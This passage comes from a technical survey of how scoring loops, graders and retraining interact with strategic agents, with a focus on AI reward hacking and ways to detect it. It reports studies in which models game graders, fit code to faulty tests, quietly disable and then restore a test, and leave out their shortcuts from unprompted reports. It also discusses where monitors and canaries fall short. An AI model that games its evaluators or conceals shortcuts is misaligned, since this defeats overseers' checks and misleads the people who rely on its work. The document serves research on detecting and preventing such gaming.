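So far the jury has committed to a rule and the applicants have responded. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that which side leads depends on how often each one updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters, and spammers do best by writing emails that will make the retrained filter lenient. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side in effect leads.

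Both sides can prefer the applicants to lead. In a one-feature version of their regression example, applicants can shift a feature by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcome. If they shift it by μ, the jury's most accurate weight for the feature is 1/(1 + μ²), and the applicants gain μ/(1 + μ²). Applicants who follow always shift by the full 2 units, so the jury sets a weight of 0.2. The applicants gain 0.4, and gaming adds 0.4 to the jury's loss. Applicants who lead shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the jury lower the weight enough to reduce their gain. The weight is then 0.5, the applicants gain 0.5, and the jury's added loss falls to 0.25.

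This version depends on a regression without a constant term. If there were a constant term, the jury could use it to subtract the shift that all applicants share, and the applicants would gain nothing. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. In their setting, only applicants who should be rejected shift their features, so subtracting the same amount from every applicant wouldn't undo the gaming.

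If engineers repair a grader within hours of each exploit, while the model changes only every few weeks, the grader is the follower. A model that took the repairs into account would use an exploit sparingly so that nobody fixed it. But Zrnic and colleagues assume that applicants learn over many rounds how the classifier reacts. A model that has learned only to raise its current score would not hold back in this way, however slowly it updates. Within one conversation, the grader usually stays fixed, so it leads.

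Applicants who do plan ahead create another problem. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study agents that accept a worse result now in order to mislead the jury and gain later. Their remedy is for the jury to learn from each action only after a delay of D rounds. Suppose that an agent can gain at most 1 per round and values a gain one round later at γ times its present value. Misleading the jury can then be worth at most

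γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings this below 0.1, so the agent will give up less than 0.1 now and respond almost as if it weren't planning. But a known exploit in the grader would also stay open for 44 rounds. Slow repair has advantages against a model that anticipates the engineers' repairs, though fast repair seems better against one that only optimizes its current score.

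### Repairing a grader after each exploit

Two studies from 2026 automate the contest between a grader and a model that games it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks and found that models given only the task description could game 16% of the graders. They then built a loop in which one model attacks a grader, another repairs it, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. Gemini 3 Flash played all three roles on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. When the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to game the graders, its success rate fell from 39.2% before the repairs to 16.7% after them.

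The repairs also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one debugging task, the repaired grader compared a program's calculations with a reference and rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up programs for graphics processors, the researchers checked each repair against a single reference solution. The final grader blocked every test attack but also rejected every honest program that two stronger models submitted. After the researchers relaxed two of its defences, it accepted 98% of one model's honest programs and 92% of the other's, and still blocked every attack.

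In October, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They moved the grader into a separate environment that the agent can't modify, then had GPT-5.6-Luna attack and repair the grader for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, in percentages of individual attempts.

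| Version of the grader | Gaming, grader hidden | Gaming, grader visible | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Separated from the agent | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

The researchers told Opus 5 to look for exploits, so these figures show how often it could game the graders, not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Against an attacker that couldn't read the grader, most of the improvement came from the separation and the first few rounds. Against one that could, the rate was still falling after ten rounds but remained above 60%.

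The honest pass rate stayed high because every repair had to pass three checks. A reviewer model looked for changes to what the task required, the system replayed known honest solutions, and a model solved the task from scratch. Without these checks, gaming when the grader was visible fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate dropped to 71.2%. Milli and colleagues describe this trade-off, which the checks made much less severe.

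These loops repair the grader before release. The attacking model stands in for future applicants, so the developers can commit to a grader that already allows for those applicants' responses, as a Stackelberg leader would. Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. With the grader visible and the same kind of checks on honest work, gaming remained at 83.3% after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. A repaired grader may have new weaknesses that attacks on the original could not have revealed.

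The success rates are also only a lower limit on how easily the graders can be gamed, because a model may miss exploits that exist. Geary and colleagues make this point about approximate best responses in general. If a perfect applicant could also game every case that a method games, counting those cases can understate the problem but never overstate it.

Some graders can't be repaired. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Faking the overwrites therefore takes no extra effort, and no rule based on the visible result can detect it.

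### Hidden and published rules

The difference between 12.1% and 63.1% in the table suggests that a developer can gain a lot by hiding the grader. Hardt and colleagues warn that a rule is hard to keep secret, because details leak and outsiders can infer it from its decisions. A scoring loop makes this easier, since every score reveals something about the grader and written feedback reveals more. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that applicants who don't know the rule will still try to manipulate their features.

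Publishing a rule can sometimes improve accuracy. Ahmadi and colleagues study a setting in which the jury picks its rule at random each round and an adversary chooses which applicants arrive. If applicants know only the probabilities, the jury can keep making more mistakes than the best fixed rule would. If they learn which rule the jury has drawn before they respond, the jury can bring its average number of extra mistakes towards zero. The researchers explain that transparency lets the jury and the applicants work together against the adversary. A grader could apply this by choosing at random among several rubrics and showing the model the one it will use. However, the result only compares the jury with the best available rule, which still performs badly if every rubric is easy to game.

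### Whether applicants respond rationally

A pass mark of 0.8 is correct only if applicants fake exactly as much as is worthwhile. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with three findings from research on people: they feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. A jury that expects rational applicants can therefore guard too much or too little against faking. In the pass-mark example, if applicants feel the cost of faking twice as strongly, they add only 0.1 to their scores, and the mark wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants. If they overrate the value of passing by half, they add 0.3, and the mark wrongly admits 10%.

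Language models may have different biases. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models used shortcuts like those people use but applied them more rigidly, and models from the same family behaved alike. This predictability could help a jury plan for applicants, but both games are much simpler than finding a weakness in a grader.

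*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) came closer to the applicant's role by having GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise 1,000 simulated applicants in each of five settings, including hiring and loans. Gaming was usually easier than real improvement. In the loan setting, one unit of effort changed the number of open credit lines four times as much as it changed monthly income. Although the models didn't see the decision rule, their advice raised scores and real qualifications about as much, on average, as the theoretical best response. GPT-5's advice did better than that response in two settings, which is possible because the theoretical applicants relied on a straight-line approximation of the rule.

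For individual applicants, the models' advice varied more than the theory predicted and spread effort more evenly across features. A jury that needs only the average response could still use the theory, but to set a pass mark it also needs to know how much responses vary. If half the applicants fake 0.1 and half fake 0.3, the average is still 0.2, but a mark of 0.8 gives the wrong result for 10% of them.

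The grader-repair experiments test this more directly, because extra information should never make a perfectly rational applicant worse off. Zeng and colleagues gave some attackers a list of publicly known exploits. Against the original graders, the list raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 95.4%. After 15 rounds of repair, Opus 5 succeeded in only 5.2% of attempts with the list, compared with 12.1% without it. The researchers suggest that the list had become outdated, and the model seems to have relied on it when it would have done better to look for exploits on its own.

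Instructions can also change a model's behaviour when the score and the available exploits stay the same. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict wording had this effect on GPT-5 in the short tasks. A model that optimised only for passing would have ignored the wording, so a developer who estimates a model's cost of faking under one prompt may get a very different figure under another.

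## Why a stable system can still be gaming its evaluator

When a scoring loop stops changing, it may have found a good way to do the work, or a way to satisfy the evaluator that no further update can beat. Convergence doesn't tell an operator which of these has happened. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A version is stable if no alternative has a lower measured loss on the data that this version produces.
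2. The measured loss leaves out part of what people want.
3. Some change available to the loop lowers the measured loss without serving the intended objective.
4. The loop can therefore adopt that change, settle, and still be gaming its evaluator.

The first premise is a definition, so anyone who rejects the argument has to deny either that the measured loss leaves something out or that the loop can exploit what it leaves out. The conclusion is only that a stable system can be gaming its evaluator, so one example is enough to support it, such as the pass mark that refitting leaves at 0.70 while 10% of applicants pass without deserving to. Once the system settles, the usual sign of gaming also disappears, because the proxy score and the held-out score both stop moving.

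To argue that gaming is likely, or even inevitable, one needs a model of how scores change behaviour.

### Effort moves to what the score covers

Economists have had such a model since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts their example of a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher spends more time preparing pupils for tests and less time teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better than a bonus.

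Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. They start from four axioms: the quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, the evaluation has fewer, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. They later add a fifth axiom about tools.

In their model, people give quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluator gives each quality it checks a weight rᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent. The rest of its motivation comes from what people want, to the extent that the agent has taken this on. The agent then divides its effort as if the weights were

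λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a checked quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unchecked one.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unchecked qualities than it would under the ideal division, which makes the work less valuable. Relative to what people want, the agent gives unchecked qualities the least weight. If one of them got its ideal share of effort, every checked quality would get more than its ideal share, and the total effort would exceed the budget.

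Suppose the agent in the Costco example has one unit of effort to divide between documenting its figures, which the grader checks, and making realistic forecasts, which it doesn't. Each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and wᵢ and rᵢ are all 1. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for documentation and 0.5 for realism. Square-root returns make effort proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent puts 0.8 into documentation and 0.2 into realism. The work is worth √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

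| λ | Effort on documentation | Score | Value of the work | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.414 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.342 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.095 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 29.3% |

With λ = 0.5, the score is 26% higher than under an even split, while the work is worth 5% less.

Wang and Huang call this outcome an equilibrium because the agent can't do better by its own mixed weights. Performative stability, by contrast, depends only on the measured loss. By the score alone, the only stable division of effort is the one in the last row, which puts none into realism. Wang and Huang treat λ as fixed, which suits a single deployed agent. But the score rises with λ. If retraining or a new prompt can change λ, a loop that keeps whatever scores better will tend to select versions that give realism less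 weight.

### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index, Dᵢ, as the ratio of the agent's weight for that quality to people's weight for it. In the example with λ = 0.5, the index is 1 for documentation and 0.5 for realism. They argue that developers can calculate it before deployment, because developers can inspect a reward model in a way that no employee can inspect a manager's judgement. For instance, if human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction compared with accuracy, and the index predicts sycophancy.

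The index is useful for comparing qualities, but Wang and Huang's own model contradicts their claim that an agent puts too little effort into any checked quality whose index is below 1. If the evaluator's weight on documentation falls from 1 to 0.9, documentation's index falls to 0.95, yet the agent still spends 0.78 on it, above the ideal 0.5. Documentation gets too much effort because its index is high compared with that of realism, even when documentation's index is below 1.

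Calculating the index for a real system would also be harder than the algebra suggests. A reward model takes text as input, not a list of qualities, so developers would need a way to vary one quality at a time. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses the same name for a different formula, based on how well a set of test probes detects each quality. Nadaf also found that an internal component's apparent contribution to a reward model's score did not predict the effect of swapping that component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The average rank correlations were −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another. This doesn't directly test Wang and Huang's index, but it shows that access to a reward model's internals doesn't make its priorities easy to read.

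### Whether gaming is inevitable

Wang and Huang conclude that gaming is a structural result of any finite evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix. One objection is that an incomplete score isn't necessarily exploitable. Suppose the Costco grader gives a single grade equal to documentation plus realism. This grade reduces two dimensions of work to one, so the axiom about evaluation holds, but the agent now weights both dimensions equally and divides its effort evenly between them.

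Wang and Huang anticipate this objection and reply that a single score lets the agent optimise in only one direction, leaving all others uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the one people value. Their proof relies on a stronger assumption than their axiom, namely that some qualities carry no weight in the score. That assumption is often realistic, though. A judge has to notice unrealistic forecasts to give an accurate overall grade, and many judges in the experiments described earlier missed comparable faults.

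How closely a score must match the intended objective depends on what the loop can choose from. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy score hackable if it ranks any two policies, or ways of behaving, in the opposite order from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one. If the model can vary its behaviour continuously in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless the proxy or the objective treats all policies as equal. But if there are finitely many policies, some imperfect proxy is always unhackable, apart from a degenerate case that the correction excludes. For example, if three programs are worth 1, 2 and 3, a test that fails the first and passes the others doesn't distinguish the second from the third, but it never scores a worse program above a better one.

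A loop that picks from a short list of prompts could therefore be safe with an imperfect score, though the theorem doesn't help developers tell whether theirs is. For a model with continuously varying behaviour, the theorem shows that an imperfect proxy ranks at least two behaviours in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that the loop will find them.

The answer also depends on what counts as gaming. Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reasonable proxy hackable only if fully optimising it gives worse results than a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before optimisation. Suppose an agent initially wastes most of its effort and spends only 0.2 on each quality, for a value of 0.89. If optimisation then puts a full unit into documentation, the value still rises to 1.00. That is 29% below the ideal, but it isn't hacking by Laidlaw and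 colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses their definition and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable. So Wang and Huang's theorem shows that the agent must fall short of the ideal, but not that optimisation must make results worse.

Another objection is that the score has little influence on behaviour. The theorem holds for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, so it shows that some value is lost but not how much. In the example, an agent with λ = 0.1 loses about 0.1%, and when λ is this small, halving it cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) presents an earlier model in which the reward also covers only some of the attributes people care about, and there too people can benefit from the agent once some of the model's assumptions are relaxed. But developers estimate λ by comparing an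 agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is difficult if the agent can tell when someone is grading it.

Some measured rates of gaming are low. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. Depending on the model, they took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Making the environment harder to exploit, for example by restricting access to files, cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant loss of successful work. But harder tasks raised the rate for every model. It rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet alone was too small to be significant.

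These rates don't measure the loss in Wang and Huang's model. An agent that never tampers with a test may still neglect whatever the test doesn't cover. Ulurmak and Kurban list neglect of unmeasured qualities separately from exploiting tests or manipulating the environment, and warn against combining them into one rate.

A small distortion may also grow as the search gets stronger. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an error, and a system keeps only the highest-scoring outputs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the result depends on whether quality or error produces extreme values more often. Stricter selection keeps helping if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error. If exceptional errors are more common, it stops helping and can then do harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a benign case in which the score becomes less and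 less useful for telling the best outputs apart, but their average quality still approaches its maximum. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the top score was mostly error, because the only output with a perfect score was almost worthless.

### Coverage as tools multiply

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse without limit as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

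T + αT(T − 1)/2,

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

The assumptions imply that much, but not the further claim that the distortion grows as coverage falls, because their theorem compares an agent with the ideal and not with agents under other levels of coverage. The table below extends the earlier example, with square-root returns and λ = 0.5. All pairs of tools interact, people value every quality equally, and the developers can check five qualities per tool.

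| Tools | Qualities | Coverage | Value lost, same weight per checked quality | Value lost, same total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the fourth column, each checked quality keeps an evaluator weight of 1. As coverage falls, the loss first rises and then drops towards zero, because an agent that faces almost no evaluation mostly follows what it has learned people want. In the last column, the evaluator's total weight always equals people's total weight, so the few qualities still checked are rewarded more strongly as coverage falls. The loss keeps growing only in this column. Which column is closer to reality depends on how a given system uses its score, which the axioms don't specify.

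Counting qualities equally may also exaggerate the problem. Many pairs of tools are rarely used together, and one test of a finished product can check several interactions at once, as the hidden tests in *SpecBench* do.

*SpecBench* shows that agents can pass visible tests but fail hidden ones when the number of visible tests doesn't grow with the program. Zhao and colleagues gave agents an average of 53 visible tests on small programs and 54 on large ones, although the large ones were about nine times as long. The worst gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so how the parts fit together probably matters more than their number. Wang and Huang suggest a more direct test, which is to give the same model more tools and measure the qualities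 its evaluation leaves out.

In Wang and Huang's model, greater capability doesn't by itself increase the distortion. If the Costco agent has two units of effort instead of one, it spends 1.6 on documentation and 0.4 on realism, and the value rises from 1.34 to 1.90. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold, a more capable agent would start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate, and the value could then fall. They give a partial argument but no proof.

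### Predictions that are accurate but undesirable

So far, stability has been a poor guide because the measured loss leaves something out. A stable system can also do badly on the measured loss itself. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that predictions that influence outcomes can still be calibrated, meaning that events with a predicted chance of 70% happen 70% of the time. This holds however people react, even if their reaction changes abruptly at a cutoff. An efficient procedure finds such predictions with a random mixture of versions, similar to Farina and Perdomo's. For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that predictions that pass a somewhat stronger calibration test are also performatively stable.

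In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published prediction p is at most ½, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between ½ and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time, so the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any predictor could do. If the forecaster always predicts 0, the event happens 1% of the time, and the error is 0.01. Always predicting 1 gives the same error.

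The forecaster who predicts ½ would pass a calibration check. The same kind of check could show that a judge's predictions of user ratings match the actual ratings without showing whether the judge had led users towards good answers or bad ones.

The example also shows the limits of the performative optimum. Predicting 0 and predicting 1 have the same measured loss, but if the event is a student's graduation, almost nobody graduates when the model predicts 0 and almost everybody does when it predicts 1.

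### What retraining settles on

Hardt offers a more hopeful result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The usual convergence theorem needs the model's influence on the data to be weak. Hardt splits the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, αf*, and a part that follows the current prediction, βf. The function f* is the stable signal, and α and β are the strengths of the two parts. If the developer adds a penalty δ on large predictions, each refit gives

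new prediction = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

The distance to the stable point is multiplied by β/(1 + δ) each round, so a large enough penalty makes the process converge even if the model's influence is much stronger than the signal. The result is a multiple of f*, which ranks items in the same order as f*. Rescaling the predictions to a constant size after every refit also works for any positive β, unless the starting predictions are exactly opposite to the signal. Hardt gives the example of clicks that are 90% due to how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% due to the item's quality, and concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality.

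That conclusion holds only if the stable part of the clicks reflects only quality. The theorem concerns the part of the measured outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which can include a lasting bias in the evaluator. Suppose a frank answer is worth 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, but users always add 0.3 to their rating for flattery. The stable signal is then 0.8 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, so retraining removes the model's own influence but still ranks the flattering answer first. Hardt's theorem shows that a model's early guesses needn't perpetuate themselves, but it doesn't rule out gaming of a constant bias.

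Even the ranking can change if feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Without a penalty, the stable prediction for an item is its signal divided by 1 − β, where β is the strength of that item's feedback. An item with a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2 ends at 0.625, while one with a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.6 ends at 1.0. Hardt includes this case in the analysis and notes that the stable point may no longer follow the signal.

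### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The effort model explains gaming as a misallocation of limited effort, which fits a neglected forecast better than it fits a program that has memorised its tests. Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes the same behaviour to three forces. Compression reduces everything people want to a simple score, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can score the same. Amplification is the pressure from training or search towards outputs that score well with little effort. In co-adaptation, the model and the evaluator adjust to each other, which often makes the evaluator's blind spots permanent instead of removing them.

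Wang and colleagues sort the resulting behaviour into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, take a shortcut and hide it behind made-up reasoning, exploit the biases of a particular judge, or tamper with the tests and tools. They expect more capable models to move up these levels.

Unlike the effort model, their account of ties between outputs can explain gaming by a model that doesn't divide its effort between checked and unchecked qualities. If a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score, the loop can still favour the one that is easier to find. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are valid proofs, 20% are fabrications that pass, and the rest fail. A loop that stops at the first attempt to pass will return a fabrication about 95% of the time.

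Compression alone does not cause gaming, for the same reason that a single accurate grade avoids distortion in the Costco example. Gaming depends on which differences the score discards and how easily the model can reach bad outputs that score the same as good ones. The hypothesis names these factors but gives no formula for them. The effort model makes more definite predictions, though some are wrong.

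Co-adaptation is the part of the hypothesis that bears most directly on stability, because it implies that a loop can settle even while engineers keep repairing the evaluator. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model and Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders, and both changes reduced gaming without eliminating it. These results fit the hypothesis, but so would almost any result short of a perfect evaluator. To test it, researchers would need to predict which blind spots a particular kind of repair will leave.

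## Detecting gaming from the record of a loop

Operators usually keep a log of a loop's scores, its successive versions and its users' reactions. A rising or steady score doesn't show that the work is good, so detecting gaming requires other evidence from the log or measurements from outside the loop.

### Two loops with the same scores

Suppose two companies each run a loop in which a grader passes or fails each answer, and both record pass rates of 50%, 62%, 70%, 75% and 78% over five rounds. A reader can't distinguish the loops by these figures. Experts then check a random sample of answers from each round, without feeding their results back into either loop.

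| Round | Pass rate in both logs | Correct in loop A | Correct in loop B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 2 | 70% | 66% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 47% |
| 4 | 78% | 73% | 41% |

Loop A is improving, while loop B is increasingly gaming its grader.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that more detailed logs would not solve the problem. The proof concerns a model trained against a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The log contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's settings at each step. The checker's verdicts are the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Training depends only on those verdicts, so the log has the same distribution in both cases. An alarm based only on the log will therefore go off equally often in both.

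Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted answer, some pattern of right and wrong answers is consistent with the log and would make a monitor's verdict on that answer wrong at least half the time.

The proof concerns changes to a model's weights, but it assumes only that correctness never affects the data the loop receives. It therefore also applies to a loop that revises a prompt against a fixed grader. It does not apply to someone who understands the task and reads the answers, because that person has knowledge that isn't in the log. Users' reactions can also reveal gaming. If customers send back faulty spreadsheets, the log contains evidence about quality that the grader missed.

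Moya and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the rest were wrong. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing one random accepted answer would have exposed the problem about 98% of the time. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

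Rarer errors take more audits to find. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, an operator needs to audit 59 randomly chosen accepted answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Looking for patterns

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) looked for signs of gaming in the log, such as a series of failures followed by a sudden success. It used impossible coding tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, on which any pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of its impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In every case, the model had written code to fit the faulty test.

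The number of consecutive failed tests before a cheat was almost useless as a warning sign. In a random pair of one cheating run and one other run, the cheating run had the longer streak about 52% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. The models typically cheated around their fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases they cheated before running any tests. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist task, by contrast, models often needed several failures and reflections to find the exploit. Ghosh's models could read the tests and see what the faulty one required.

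A model judge that read the full record was much more effective. It caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules, such as a search for test inputs copied into the program, caught only 27 cheats. The judge also caught every cheat when it read only the agent's final report, because the agents always disclosed the special case when asked for a report. When they weren't asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats.

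These results may not carry over to better-hidden cheating, since the special cases were easy to recognise and the judge was itself Sonnet 5.5. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that model monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks.

Detection also depends on what the operator logs. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the faulty test, ran the suite and then restored the original file. This was visible in the record of individual commands but left no trace in the finished files.

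### Safeguards in a production system

After the failures described earlier, Wahi rebuilt the prompt-optimisation system with several safeguards. One is the Teacher, a language model that grades each proposed change to a prompt and starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. This should prevent the kind of drift seen in the essay experiment, where a judge stayed close to human ratings when it saw each essay separately.

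The Teacher still approved six changes that lowered the pass rate when the system tried them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system then reversed all six. The Teacher reads only the text of a change, so it can't tell how the agent will behave with it. The model that drafts the changes gets up to three attempts per round and keeps the Teacher's objections in its context, so it may learn to get the Teacher's approval instead of writing a better prompt.

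Removing a judge's history also does not remove biases in its weights. One of Wahi's judges gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The service never released memory and would eventually crash under load.

Another safeguard is a frozen set of held-out cases. In Wahi's largest suite, the optimiser learned from 81 cases and had no access to the other 19. The system reported only the overall pass rate on those 19, so details of individual failures could not influence the next revision. In one run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and 10.5 points on the 19, which Wahi considers good evidence of real improvement. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The other suites had four to eight held-out cases or none at all.

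More held-out cases would have made that estimate more precise, but they would not have exposed the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary, because the same judge would have scored them. Wahi acknowledges that the resulting jump in approval looked exactly like real progress on the scoreboard.

Wahi also plants canaries, cases with absurd expected answers like the one that exposed the earlier copying. A perfect score on a suite that contains one triggers a search for leaked answers. This can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers. But a canary doesn't detect padding with favoured words, because padding won't produce the absurd answer. A system that copies selectively could also fail the canary on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

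Over about 50 rounds, the safeguards logged 13 rejections or reversals, only one of which came from a canary. That count doesn't measure how much gaming went undetected.

Impossible coding tasks are canaries too, and their design affects whether they detect cheating. In Ghosh's results, Sonnet passed 43% of the tasks with one wrong expected value and Opus passed 5.6%, but no model passed any task with contradictory tests. A suite of only contradictory tasks would have shown no cheating. If results on different tasks were independent, ten tasks with a wrong value would catch Sonnet almost every time but miss Opus more than half the time.

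A canary causes false alarms if honest work can pass it. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues ran the original solution and an unmodified program against each altered test suite for their larger software tasks. At least one of the two passed in 8.8% of the tasks whose tests expected a wrong value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, so they removed those tasks.

### Changing the evaluator

If a model has learned to exploit a detail of the evaluator, changing that detail should lower the model's score without affecting the scores of honest work. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to logic puzzles about trains. The model sees which trains go east and has to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The basic checker tests only whether the model's answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

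The researchers then renamed all the trains and cars and scored the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of the old names fails. The renaming also exposed answers that looked like rules but contained a list of specific cars.

GPT-5-mini used 0 such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles and 40 in the easier half. Helff and colleagues also trained the same model twice, changing only the checker. The gap between the model's scores before and after renaming grew during training with the basic checker but stayed near zero during training with the renamed puzzles.

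The test works on a model's outputs alone, but it requires a change that is known to leave good answers good. Renaming trains clearly qualifies. For contract analysis, an operator might have another model rewrite each explanation without the terms the judge tends to reward, then score it again. A lower score would suggest that those terms had inflated the original score, unless the rewrite had also removed substance. The test would miss gaming that doesn't depend on the changed detail, and Helff and colleagues tried it on only one kind of puzzle.

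Developers can also test a checker before any model learns to exploit it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many generated inputs to see which bad ones it accepts. For example, a checker might treat a program's printed output as proof that the program works. Fuzzing finds errors in the checker, but it doesn't show whether a particular model will exploit them.

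### Changing the deployed version slightly

An operator can test whether users or the evaluator are reacting to a system by changing the system slightly and seeing how the data change. Gao and colleagues describe a version of this method called policy perturbation. The operator deploys the current version alongside copies that each have one setting raised by a small amount, η. The difference between a copy's data and the current version's data, divided by η, estimates how strongly that setting affects the data.

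The estimate can require a lot of data. In the earlier example of the coin that responds to predictions, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the chance of heads from 75% to 77.5% on flips marked +1. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives the true sensitivity of 0.25. But with 1,000 such flips from each version, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily miss the reaction. With 100,000 flips from each, the standard error falls to 0.019. A larger change in θ would also reduce the noise, but if the reaction isn't linear, the estimate would be a less accurate measure of how the data respond near the current version.

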